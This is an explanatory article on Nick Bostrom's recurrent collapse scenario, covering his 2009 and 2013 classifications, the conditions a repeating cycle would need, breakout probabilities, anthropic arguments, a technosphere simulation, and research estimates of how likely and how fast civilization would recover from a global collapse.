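# Recurrent collapse: Bostrom's scenario of civilization repeatedly rising and falling

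## What is the recurrent collapse scenario?

Recurrent collapse is a possible long-term future in which technologically advanced civilization breaks down across the whole world, later generations rebuild it, and the same thing happens again and again without humanity ever rising beyond roughly the kind of life people lead now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set the scenario out in an essay whose draft he circulated in 2007. The finished essay, Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), appeared in the collection *New Waves in Philosophy of Technology*. (A shorter piece with the same title, which he published that year in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, does not contain the scenario or the classification around it.)

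In the essay, Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families. He considers timescales that are very long but not astronomical, and suggests a hundred thousand years as a working figure. In *extinction*, humanity dies out and leaves no meaningful successor. In *recurrent collapse*, civilization repeatedly falls and rises again. In a *plateau*, technological development levels off, either near today's level or after further progress that doesn't transform human life. In *posthumanity*, technological development continues until it does transform human life.

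Posthumanity is also the ceiling under which the cycle of collapse has to stay, so its definition matters. A posthuman condition, as Bostrom uses the term, has at least one of these marks:

- a population above one trillion
- a life expectancy above 500 years
- a large share of people whose mental abilities exceed today's human maximum by more than two standard deviations
- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time
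- psychological suffering as a rare occurrence
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these

Meeting any one of these criteria is enough. A trillion people with ordinary bodies and lifespans would qualify, since the definition does not require anyone to modify human nature. Bostrom concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary, but its thresholds are far from present conditions. When he wrote, about 6.6 billion people were alive and average life expectancy was 67, so population would have had to grow about 150-fold, or life expectancy more than sevenfold. A civilization could therefore become much richer and more capable than today's and then collapse without ever having left the human condition.

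### The shape of the curve

A chart in the essay plots technological development against time. The vertical axis has bands for the pre-human, human and posthuman conditions, and the only date on the horizontal axis is 2007. One line shows annihilation, perhaps a few decades after the present. The other shows recurrent collapse, swinging up and down indefinitely within the human condition. Bostrom warns that the vertical axis does not measure value, so "up" does not have to mean "better". For the same reason, he writes "technological development" where others would write "progress". The chart is a schematic, with no scale for how long a cycle lasts or how far civilization falls each time, whether back to farming or only to early industry.

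The astrobiology researchers Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) have since quantified a curve of this kind. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, they simulated ten futures for civilization over a thousand years, including one called Ouroboros, after the snake that eats its own tail. In that future, civilization uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate and collapses when the stock runs out. It keeps 60 percent of its technological capacity, lies dormant for about 70 years, then starts again with 35 percent of the original resources. With these central parameter values, the first run lasts about 615 years and the second about 215. Technological capacity nearly doubles before the first collapse, but reaches only about one and a half times its starting level before the second.

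These parameters are assumptions that Blanco and colleagues derived from a narrative, so the dates mean little in themselves. More important, the model restores a share of the resources after every collapse and has no level of technology at which the cycle stops, so civilization can always rise again. Bostrom has to work out whether it actually would.

The idea that history is cyclical is much older than the recurrent collapse scenario. Bostrom finds it in the dharmic religions, among the ancient Mayans and many ancient Greeks, and later in Nietzsche. He rejects it as an account of the past because the universe began a finite time ago and humans have existed for about two hundred thousand years, far too short a time for history to have run through all its possible states and started over. Recurrent collapse is a narrower idea that concerns only the future. It requires the level of technology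 to keep returning to the same range, but doesn't imply that the same events will recur.

As in the older view, though, development within a single cycle can rise steadily for a long time. Two centuries of industrial growth are therefore not enough to show whether people today are on a lasting ascent or in the rising phase of a first cycle.

### From one collapse to many

Bostrom arrives at the scenario by asking what could follow a collapse, one fork at a time.

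Bostrom first distinguishes local from global collapse. In a local collapse, one society fails while other advanced societies survive and carry on from where it left off. This may be terrible for the people in it, but it is unlikely to decide the future of humanity. Bostrom remarks that every collapse in history has been local. These include the fall of Rome and the cases behind the best-known general theories of why societies fail, those of Joseph Tainter and Jared Diamond. Tainter emphasizes the growing burden of social complexity, while Diamond gives a large role to environmental damage. A global collapse would need a new cause, which might be a nuclear war, a catastrophic change in the global environment, or economies so dependent on one another that all are vulnerable at once.

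No global collapse has happened yet, which is reassuring. It also means that any claim about the aftermath of one is an extrapolation from societies that had functioning neighbors, which the survivors of a global collapse would not have.

After a global collapse, either people eventually rebuild an advanced civilization or nobody ever can. Bostrom counts the second outcome as an existential disaster, although he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive but never be able to rebuild from.

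If people do rebuild, the new civilization faces the same hazards as the old one. It may last, in which case humanity either plateaus or rises to posthumanity. It may fall in a way that causes human extinction. Or it may fall but leave survivors, whose descendants eventually build another advanced civilization that faces the same three possibilities. In the recurrent collapse scenario, this third outcome keeps repeating, and humanity neither goes extinct nor builds a civilization that lasts.

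The scenario describes a whole history, so no single event can bring it about. Even ten global collapses would not put humanity in it, since the eleventh civilization might last. Nobody living through a particular collapse or rebuilding could know that they were in the scenario. Even a good explanation of one collapse would not explain the pattern, which requires a cause that works every time.

### Why one recovered collapse is not an existential catastrophe

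Under Bostrom's definition, an existential catastrophe either wipes out intelligent life from Earth prematurely or drastically and permanently destroys its potential to develop in desirable ways. A collapse from which humanity returns to advanced technology doesn't qualify, because the destruction isn't permanent. From the standpoint of humanity as a whole, he calls such a setback "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In his examples, even an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would probably leave survivors, and so might a pandemic that infected 95 percent of the world's population and killed everyone it infected, if some groups quarantined themselves in time.

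The line sounds callous, but Bostrom immediately adds that, as far as moral attitudes go, perhaps people should simply regard both kinds of disaster as unimaginably bad. He notes that judging how much worse it would be to lose everyone than to lose 99 percent of people and recover requires a theory of value.

A permanent collapse is also different from a long one, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might bring down civilization, distinguishes the two. Organizational and technological capacities might stay reduced for centuries while recovery remains possible. Societies can recover without recreating today's institutions and technologies, as long as they keep or regain the capacities that a viable future requires. By that standard, a thousand-year dark age followed by an industrial society quite unlike the present one could count as a recovered collapse.

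Philosophers still disagree about how to define existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the candidate definitions and discusses whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. If it is a large loss of expected value, then a collapse that greatly reduced humanity's chances of a good future could be an existential catastrophe when it happened, even if humanity later achieved that future. Under Bostrom's definition, which refers to potential, that collapse would not count.

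If humanity recovers from each collapse, no single collapse destroys its potential. The loss in recurrent collapse must therefore come from the repetition, which uses up humanity's time without ever letting it get further.

### The 2013 version

Four years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* included that loss in a formal classification of existential risks. Each of its four classes depends on the idea of technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as having capabilities that bring both economic productivity and control over nature close to their feasible maximum. A mature civilization could presumably colonize space on a large scale with self-replicating probes, re-engineer human biology, and build superintelligent minds. It would not have to do any of these things to count as mature, as long as it could do them quickly if it chose to.

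*Human extinction* now means extinction before technological maturity. *Permanent stagnation* means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. *Flawed realization* means that humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. *Subsequent ruination* means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them permanently. Recurrent collapse becomes a subclass of permanent stagnation. The old families correspond roughly to the new classes as follows.

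| Course of events | Family in 2009 | Class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out early | Extinction | Human extinction |
| Civilization collapses and never regains its lost capabilities | None of its own | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) |
| Civilization keeps collapsing and recovering | Recurrent collapse | Permanent stagnation (recurrent collapse) |
| Development levels off too low | Plateau | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) |
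| Humanity rises beyond the human condition | Posthumanity | Depends on whether it reaches maturity, and how |

The match in the bottom row is loose because Bostrom has raised the upper limit of the band within which civilization rises and falls. A civilization whose members lived to 500 would have been posthuman by the 2009 list, and so outside the scenario. By the 2013 definition it might still be far short of maturity, and it could collapse and recover repeatedly while remaining in the recurrent collapse class. The band now runs from whatever technology survival requires up to technological maturity. Bostrom still regards the modern human condition as a narrow range within the space of possibilities. But a civilization can stay within a wider band more easily, so in this one respect the 2013 scenario requires slightly less than the original did.

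Bostrom's evaluation also changed. The vertical axis was neutral in 2009, but in 2013 he calls the permanent loss of the chance to reach maturity a prima facie enormous loss, because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Permanent stagnation and human extinction are still descriptive classes. Saying that humanity never reached maturity requires no value judgment, unlike calling a realization flawed or a later development ruinous. His definition of an existential catastrophe also does not require the outcome to be bad all things considered.

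Bostrom's paper briefly describes recurrent collapse as "a never-ending cycle of collapse followed by recovery", but he explains in note 15 that the cycle is not strictly endless. It goes on for a very long time and ends with human extinction, without humanity ever having reached technological maturity. The cycle could hardly last forever, because the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps in around a billion years, and a humanity that never got beyond the cycle might have no means of surviving that.

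In Bostrom's 2009 argument, a series of collapses that ended in extinction belonged to the extinction family. In 2013, a long enough series counts as recurrent collapse even if it ends in extinction. This blurs the border between the two categories, because such a series also fits the wording of the human extinction class, in which humanity dies out before maturity. Bostrom sets no minimum number of cycles or years. Two collapses in a thousand years followed by extinction seems closer to plain extinction than a thousand collapses over a million years, but the difference is one of degree.

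How the cycle ends matters as much as how long it lasts. If the last recovery led to technological maturity, the stagnation would not have been permanent, and the earlier collapses would only have delayed humanity's progress. Bostrom is not very concerned about delays, and describes even several million years as brief compared with the time it would take to put cosmic resources to use.

Because of this concession, an objection to the scenario must give some idea of how soon the cycle of collapse and recovery would end. Showing that the cycle cannot go on forever would not refute the 2013 version, in which civilization could fall and regain advanced technology over and over for a very long time, then go extinct without having reached maturity.

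## Could a cycle of collapse and recovery last?

For civilization to keep returning to the same band of technology, something has to stop it from leaving the band in either direction. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom concludes that recurrent collapse requires a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism". Such a mechanism pushes a quantity back whenever it strays, as a thermostat does with room temperature. It would have to bring down every civilization before that civilization reached the posthuman condition, and still let the survivors of every collapse rebuild.

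In 2013 Bostrom restated this as three conditions on whatever causes the collapses:

- It is strong enough to bring down civilization across the whole world.
- It is not strong enough to cause human extinction.
- It can plausibly recur each time people rebuild civilization to a certain level, despite random differences in starting conditions and despite their attempts to learn from their predecessors' failures.

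Many disasters could meet the first two conditions once. A large nuclear war might, but it would depend on leaders, alliances and accidents that would be different next time. Bostrom therefore rules out any factor that would affect only some advanced civilizations or that they would have a realistic chance of counteracting. With enough attempts, one civilization would escape, so a factor that made 99 civilizations in 100 collapse would still not explain an unending cycle.

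### Causes that might recur

Tainter's and Diamond's theories are a natural starting point for this question, though they were devised for other purposes. In Tainter's theory, societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, infrastructure, armies and colonies. Past some point, each addition takes more resources than it brings in. A society that cannot scale back has little in reserve for the next shock and eventually collapses into a simpler form. Utah State University quotes Tainter as saying that, once a society enters this stage, collapse becomes "a mathematical likelihood", given enough time.

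Tainter's theory can explain why humanity would survive repeated collapses. Nothing in the process threatens the species, and because a collapse removes the complexity that had become a burden, the survivors can start again with investments that bring good returns. The theory has more trouble explaining a global collapse, because a strong neighbor usually absorbs a failing state. But Tainter allows that a cluster of competing states can collapse together, as he thinks the Mayan centers did, because no state can safely cut back while its rivals keep investing in complexity. Today's states might form one worldwide cluster, with no outside power to absorb them. Tainter says that global connections allow societies either to support neighbors in crisis or to undergo total collapse together, and that humanity "tends to muddle through".

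Under this theory, a society could still escape the cycle in two ways. It might manage to scale back its complexity, and only one society would have to succeed for the cycle to end. Or it might reach the posthuman condition before the returns on added complexity ran out. Bostrom doubts that the necessary technologies would require much more social complexity than already exists.

Diamond's list of environmental causes of collapse includes deforestation, soil and water problems, overhunting and population growth. For modern societies he adds climate change, toxic chemicals, energy shortages and full use of the Earth's photosynthetic capacity, some of which could act worldwide. He also explains that people might fail to respond because of "creeping normalcy", in which fluctuations hide a slow decline, so people accept many small losses that they would have resisted as one large loss. This explains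 one society's failure well, but it's less convincing for a tenth civilization that could study the ruins, and perhaps the records, of nine others.

Bostrom also doubts that climate change is strong enough to cause collapse. He cites an estimate from the Stern Review, a report for the British government, that unchecked warming would be equivalent to permanently cutting consumption per person by 5 to 20 percent. By comparison, world output per person rose by some 860 percent over the twentieth century. But these are averages, so they are little help in judging whether sudden or very unequal damage could set off a political breakdown.

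Environmental damage could produce a cycle if the resources that civilization uses up can renew. Forests can regrow and soils can recover while few people are farming, so a civilization could exhaust them, collapse, rise again centuries later and exhaust them again. If a resource does not renew, each civilization has less of it than the one before. That looks more like a one-way decline toward unrecovered collapse, unless a later civilization learns to do without the resource, which would remove the cause of the collapses.

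More recently, Manheim suggested in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that if technological development continues indefinitely, the interconnected systems of advanced economies will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Part of the reasoning is arithmetic. If a system needs all of its *N* parts, and each part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ). A system of a hundred such parts, each with a 1 percent chance of failing, has a 63 percent chance of failing.

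Real failures are often not independent. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbors if it lost one of them. A modern farm and its neighbors may all need satellite positioning, specialized chips and remote servers. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from a single factory.

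Manheim adds that a total collapse can happen only if societies cannot return to simpler systems, failures are rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and failures spread or share a cause. Firms also have too little incentive to prevent such a collapse. A firm can lose no more than its own business, so it spends less on reliability than would be best for everyone who depends on it.

Those incentives would probably return with any rebuilt market economy, and a collapse would clear away the fragile systems, so the process could start again. But Manheim says the hypothesis would be refuted if critical technologies came to favor robustness over efficiency, if resources became so abundant that robustness required little sacrifice, or if engineers got much better at finding weak points in advance. Manheim's remedy, deliberate investment in resilience, would clearly appeal to people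 who knew how the last civilization fell. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how long collapse would take, so a civilization might reach technological maturity before its systems failed.

An easily made weapon fits the three conditions best. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a *black ball* is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. One example is a history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In the pessimistic version, societies split into factions and fight civil wars with these weapons. The disintegration may stop only when nobody can build a bomb any more, even from scrap. Survivors pass on the knowledge, which becomes usable again once people relearn how to make sheet glass and electric generators. If they forget it,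 later physicists rediscover it.

The cycle regulates itself, because collapse removes the means of destruction before everyone is dead, and recovery restores them. Learning from the past helps less than usual, because survivors who pass on the lesson also pass on how to build the means of destruction.

If people can rebuild the weapon as soon as they have glass and generators again, civilization may never regain advanced technology, and the result would be an unrecovered collapse rather than a cycle. In 2013 Bostrom used an ineradicable discovery of this kind to illustrate how a collapse could become permanent. A cycle requires a black ball that comes late enough in technological development, or takes long enough to do its damage, for each civilization to flourish first.

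A rebuilt civilization could also escape the cycle if extremely effective policing and world governance let it survive its black ball. Bostrom's hypothesis applies to what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. A civilization that left this condition might also be a tyranny that never developed any further, which would be a plateau rather than a cycle. Bostrom leaves open whether any black ball exists. He also defines "devastation" as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade, and a technology could do that much damage without causing a global collapse.

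### How many cycles could the pattern survive?

Each of these causes could plausibly bring down several civilizations in a row, but none guarantees that every civilization will fall or that every collapse will leave people able to rebuild. Each cycle therefore carries some chance of breakout, where the pattern ends in posthumanity, technological maturity, unrecovered collapse, or extinction.

If each cycle has the same chance *p* of ending the pattern, the pattern survives *n* cycles with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, even if *p* is small.

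| Chance of breakout per cycle | Survives 10 cycles | Survives 50 cycles | Survives 100 cycles | Survives 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

Nobody knows how likely extinction would be in each cycle. Bostrom mentions an informal poll, mainly of academic experts on catastrophic risks, whose median estimate was a 19 percent chance of human extinction before 2100. If each cycle carried that risk, the pattern would have a 12 percent chance of lasting ten cycles, even without counting the chance that a civilization would advance enough to escape the cycle. But Bostrom attributes most of the risk to technologies that people have yet to develop. A civilization that always collapsed before developing them would avoid those particular risks.

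The chance might also change from cycle to cycle. In 2009 Bostrom put the general result this way: unless the chance of breakout "converges to zero at a sufficiently rapid rate", the pattern will end with probability one. It isn't enough for the chance to shrink toward zero. Suppose it is 1/(*n* + 1) in cycle *n*, so 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/3 in the next, then 1/4. The probability of surviving *N* cycles is

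1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *N*/(*N* + 1) = 1/(*N* + 1),

which falls to zero as *N* grows. Now suppose the chance is 1/(*n* + 1)², so 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. The probability of surviving *N* cycles is (*N* + 2)/(2(*N* + 1)), which never falls below one half. This pattern has an even chance of continuing forever. What matters is whether the chances, added up over all cycles, come to a finite total.

The slower decline matches exactly the odds that someone would calculate if they believed the chance of breakout was constant but thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each cycle that the pattern survived would be evidence that the chance was low, though the pattern would still be certain to end.

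It's hard to think of a process that would make the chance of a breakout fall fast enough for the cycle to last. Dwindling resources might lower the peak of each cycle, keeping later civilizations further from posthumanity and perhaps from the most dangerous weapons. But ever lower peaks lead to collapse without recovery, which is also a breakout. Accumulating knowledge would tend to make an upward breakout more likely. Bostrom thinks a plateau could last longer because a very stable political system could hold civilization at one level, while a cycle of collapses is incompatible with that kind of stability.

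The argument holds even over a finite time. If a cycle takes 10,000 years and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for 100,000 cycles. The chance of a breakout in each cycle would have to be about 7 in a million for the pattern to have even odds of lasting through all of them. A chance that low is very hard to believe for a process as variable as the rise and fall of civilizations.

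However, only ten cycles of 10,000 years each fit in the hundred thousand years that Bostrom used as a working figure in 2009. The pattern has an even chance of surviving ten cycles if the chance of breakout is just under 7 percent per cycle. The argument doesn't rule out even a few dozen cycles. With a 1 percent chance of breakout per cycle, the pattern would have a 74 percent chance of surviving thirty cycles, which at 10,000 years each would last longer than humans have existed so far.

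### Why would people today be in the first cycle?

Bostrom has another argument, in note 18 of the 2013 paper, which would count against even a modest number of cycles. If many cycles were typical and each had a similar population, most people in technological civilizations would live in one of the later cycles, yet people today are in the first. Bostrom suggests that extinction or transformation might therefore be more likely than one would naively suppose.

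The argument's strength depends on how people should reason about their own position among observers. For example, one could start by giving even odds to two hypotheses, that humanity will have one technological cycle and that it will have ten of equal population.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who ever actually exist in some reference class, the set of observers they count as comparable to themselves. A random person is certain to be in the first cycle if history has only one cycle, but has a one in ten chance if it has ten. Learning that one is in the first cycle therefore raises the probability of a single cycle from 1/2 to 10/11, or about 91 percent.

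Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all possible observers, which favors hypotheses with more observers. The ten-cycle history contains ten times as many people, so it gets ten times the weight. The one-in-ten chance of being in its first cycle cancels this advantage, so the odds remain even. Philosophers have not settled which assumption is correct.

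Even with self-sampling, the result is sensitive to the assumed population sizes. If each of the nine later cycles had only a tenth of the first cycle's population, the probability of a single cycle would rise to just 66 percent. The case for transformation is even weaker, because a posthuman future might contain trillions of people. If they belong in the reference class, living before all of them is more surprising than living in the first of ten ordinary cycles.

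Note 18 seems to have attracted little direct discussion, but astrobiology has a close parallel. In *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, Whitmire (2017) starts from the fact that humans are the first technological species on Earth, although he estimates that the planet's habitable lifetime offers between 4.6 and 23 opportunities for one to evolve. He hypothesizes that such species typically destroy the biosphere when they die out, which leaves no time for a successor. Starting from even odds, he calculates a probability of 82 to 96 percent that this hypothesis is true. He uses the same formula as in the ten-cycle example, with the number of opportunities in place of cycles.

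Yet Whitmire rejects the kind of sampling that note 18 requires. He instead compares humans with technological species that exist now on other planets. He objects to the doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births to infer that the total number of humans is unlikely to be vastly larger. He argues that nobody can be a random selection from all the humans who will ever live, because future humans are not available for selection. In the Second World War the Allies estimated the number of German tanks from the serial numbers of captured ones, but they could not have used those numbers to work out how many tanks Germany would ever build. If he is right, people living before any global collapse are bound to find themselves in the first cycle, and can learn nothing about later cycles from that.

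*Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, raises a different objection to doomsday reasoning. Such reasoning assumes that some natural regularity governs humanity's past and future lifespan, and that the present moment is not special. Population and technology have changed so rapidly in recent times that both assumptions look doubtful. Archaeology also provides evidence about collapse, so there is no need to reason as if nothing else were known. Note 18 is a much weaker reason than the breakout argument for doubting a long cycle, because it depends so heavily on disputed assumptions.

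### A cycle in a simulation

Blanco and colleagues built a model in which civilization can repeatedly collapse and recover. They simulated a thousand years of each of their ten futures 200 times, with small random variations in most of the parameters. While a civilization is active, its technological capacity rises by a fixed amount each year and its stock of resources falls by a fixed amount. It collapses when the stock runs out, or when a yearly random draw produces an external shock, such as misaligned AI or catastrophic environmental change. Collapse leaves a set fraction of the technology and no usable resources. After a dormant period, the stock returns to a set fraction of its original size and growth resumes.

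Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapsed, but Blanco and colleagues had given them no resource depletion and no external hazard. The tenth, Transhumanism, avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs. Among the seven, a centralized authoritarian society collapsed nearly ten times on average. Living with the Land was active 38 percent of the time, because its restored stock lasted 24 years between dormant periods of about a century. Deus Ex Machina, a future of aggressive technological expansion, was active 91 percent of the time even though it collapsed in every run.

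In the Ouroboros future, the first run starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it lasts about 615 years. The second starts with only 280 units and, at the same rate, lasts about 215 years. Counting the 70 dormant years between them, the second collapse comes around year 900, and the third run has barely started when the simulation stops.

Continuing the arithmetic past year 1,000 gives an endless cycle. Every later run starts with 280 units, because the rule restores a share of the original stock. The peaks of technology fall from about 1.9 times the starting level to about 0.8 times and stay there, because each run then regains exactly the 40 percent that the previous collapse destroyed. This is a homeostatic mechanism of the kind Bostrom asks for, but it comes entirely from the recovery rule. If each collapse instead left 35 percent of the stock that the previous run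 had started with, successive runs would last about 615, 215, 75 and 26 years, and civilization would fade out after fewer than a thousand active years in total.

Blanco and colleagues found that the fraction of resources restored and the rate of depletion generally had the largest effects on the results, except in a high-tech, high-risk future called Sword of Damocles, where external shocks mattered most. The share of technology that survived a collapse had a negligible effect because technology in the model's equations does not influence resource use, exposure to shocks or the speed of recovery. A simulated civilization cannot learn from the last collapse, so the model automatically meets Bostrom's hardest condition.

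The model has limits beyond its assumed parameter values. Blanco and colleagues describe the assumption of steady technological growth as a significant simplification. They also exclude post-biological intelligence and expansion into the galaxy, two of the main ways a civilization might advance out of the cycle. The equations leave out extinction as well, so the model cannot show whether a cycle would end.

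## Would civilization recover from a global collapse?

The cycle continues only if people rebuild after every collapse. In 2009 Bostrom found it hard to think of a collapse that humanity would survive but never rebuild from. He had sounded less sure seven years earlier in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which used the term *crunch* for a future in which human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. He wrote that modern civilization might collapse and never return because people "may have used up too many of the easily available resources" that a primitive society would need to rebuild.

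The two positions are closer than they seem. Even in 2002 Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than sudden extinction, and he noted that surviving information about modern technology could make rebuilding easier. By 2013 he was asking pessimists to explain what would prevent recovery, since one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse. In note 16 he gives three possibilities: the permanent loss of a resource critical to recovery, an irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool, or a discovery that can't be eradicated, much like the black ball in his later work.

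As for the gene pool, Bostrom had considered in 2002 whether natural selection might gradually make people less intelligent, and had set the worry aside because evolution is much slower than technological change. This argument is weaker for a society that has lost its technology, but a few thousand years is still a short time for evolution. Later disputes are mostly about resources and obstacles that aren't on his list.

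### What past recoveries can show

Past populations usually recovered from declines, often within about a century. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 regions from the Arctic to the tropics, using records that together span 30,000 years. More people leave more remains for archaeologists to date, so the number of radiocarbon dates from a period is a rough index of population. Riris and colleagues fitted a growth curve to each region and counted a downturn whenever the index fell significantly below it. They found 154 downturns with a median length of 98 years, and only 29 lasted more than 500 years.

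Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered better afterwards. Farmers and herders had more downturns than several other groups but were more resilient overall. The researchers speculate that a downturn gives survivors a chance to learn about their environment and pass on what works. If so, the result offers little reassurance about a global collapse, because the world has never been through one.

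The link between frequency and resilience may also be weaker than it looks. The study measured frequency by dividing a downturn's position in its region's sequence by the downturn's length in years. A region's tenth downturn therefore scores 200 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but 20 if it lasted 500. Short downturns count as frequent partly because they are short, and they also have less time to become deep. Recovery was usually incomplete, with the index still below its starting level at the end of the downturn in 86 percent of cases. The index also tracks population, so it doesn't show whether people kept their technical knowledge.

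Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, come closer to the question of technology. They used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to score each society's complexity from features such as its size, administrative layers, money and use of writing. They lined up the histories of 23 regions at the moment each crossed a threshold of complexity. The combined data followed an S-shaped curve, and the rise from low to high complexity took roughly 2,500 years, or 4,000 with looser definitions of where the rise begins and ends.

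Wand and Hoyer left out another 12 regions, including every one in Oceania and Australia, because they never crossed the threshold. The 2,500-year figure therefore measures how long the climb took where people completed it, and doesn't show how likely people are to complete it. The excluded regions may only have needed more time, since their records cover about 600 years on average, compared with nearly 6,000 for the others.

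The data also stop before industrialization. If farming takes about 2,000 years to become established, as it did in the Near East, and industrialization takes another 500 at the end, foragers would need around 5,000 years to regain modern technology. The 500-year figure is the least certain, because industrialization has started only once.

All of this evidence comes from local collapses and local growth, in which neighbors contributed much. Wand and Hoyer found that in most of their regions, the rise to high complexity included developments that came from outside through conquest or influence. No region reached that level under a single continuous set of institutions. The fall of Rome is a common example of recovery from collapse, but MichaelA (2020), in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, points out that it was gradual, left many parts of the world unaffected, and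 didn't destroy every element of civilization even in the places it affected. Hiroshima had trains running again within days of the atomic bomb, but the rest of Japan was still there to help.

Past collapses were also smaller than the scenarios in this debate, which often involve the loss of 90 or 99 percent of the world's people. The Black Death killed around a tenth, and no collapse in history has killed more than a fifth, according to A Happier World, a video channel that summarized the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

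### How long would recovery take?

Luisa Rodriguez, who researched the question under Lewis Dartnell's supervision, has tried to quantify the answer. She pessimistically assumes that survivors lose both industry and farming. If the climate is stable, she expects farming to return within years, because people in several parts of the world took it up independently after the last glacial period. The length of the recovery then depends on how long industry takes to return.

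Industry first arose about 10,000 years after farming. One case is not enough to tell whether that was quick or slow. Rodriguez assumes that industrialization has the same chance of starting in any year. Her main estimate is an average wait of 10,000 years, with a 90 percent interval of 500 to 30,000. For her pessimistic estimate, she assumes that Britain was lucky and that industry would have arrived as early as it did in only one history out of ten. This raises the average wait to 90,000 years, with an interval of 4,400 to 280,000.

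But survivors would have advantages that early farmers lacked. She gives each difference a multiplier for the speed of recovery:

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover materials, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
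| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges together gives 2.7, and the high ends 90, so recovery would be about 3 to 90 times faster than the first time. Dividing the average waits by these numbers gives 100 to 3,700 years for the main estimate and 1,000 to 33,000 years for the pessimistic one.

The remaining question is whether a natural disaster would kill everyone first. If the chance of extinction is *r* each year and recovery takes *T* years, the chance of lasting long enough is (1 − *r*)ᵀ. Rodriguez takes her values of *r* from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who inferred upper limits from how long humans have already survived. The genus *Homo* has such a long record that its annual risk is probably below 1 in 870,000. Using only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, the risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below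 1 in 14,000. Recomputing the results gives:

| Time to recover industry | Risk of 1 in 870,000 | Risk of 1 in 87,000 | Risk of 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 96% | 77% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 68% | 9% |
| 103,000 years | 89% | 31% | 0.06% |

Rodriguez reports a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of recovery at the lowest risk. The low end should be 96 percent, because 97 percent corresponds to a recovery that takes 30,000 years, not 33,000. The difference is larger at the highest risk, where she gives 32 percent for the slowest recovery and the formula gives 9 percent.

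The bottom row is an addition to her estimates. Her range of recovery times reflects uncertainty about the speed-up, but it uses only the average wait for industry. The added row divides the top of her pessimistic interval, 280,000 years, by the smallest speed-up, which gives 103,000 years. Her estimates also depend heavily on a multiplier for surviving institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without it, recovery could be anywhere from half as fast as the first time to nine times as fast. The slowest average recovery would then take about 165,000 years, which still leaves an 83 percent chance of survival at the lowest risk.

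So asteroids and supervolcanoes are probably not the main threat to recovery. A more serious problem is that the calculation only tests whether people would survive long enough for industry to return. It assumes that industry would return if they did, but the dispute is about whether something might permanently prevent that.

Rodriguez wrote the draft between October 2019 and April 2020 and posted it more than two years later, with a warning that some parts are probably substantially wrong. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Wiblin and Harris (2021) report her best guess that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at the longest. By the time she posted the draft, she thought lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when writing it, mainly because of climate change.

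Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, are much less confident than Rodriguez, whose estimate is 96 percent or more. They think farming would probably survive a catastrophe or return after one, but that industry, once lost, is about as likely to return as not. They offer this as a tentative sketch and give no exact figures.

MacAskill's view, as A Happier World presents it, is closer to hers. If 99 percent of people died, 80 million would remain, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, and they could study the machines and libraries left behind. They would probably industrialize again, though it might take centuries and would be very hard without accessible coal. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on collapse and recovery, commented under A Happier World's script that a collapse without recovery is unlikely but that nobody can rule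 it out. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

### Was industrialization a lucky accident?

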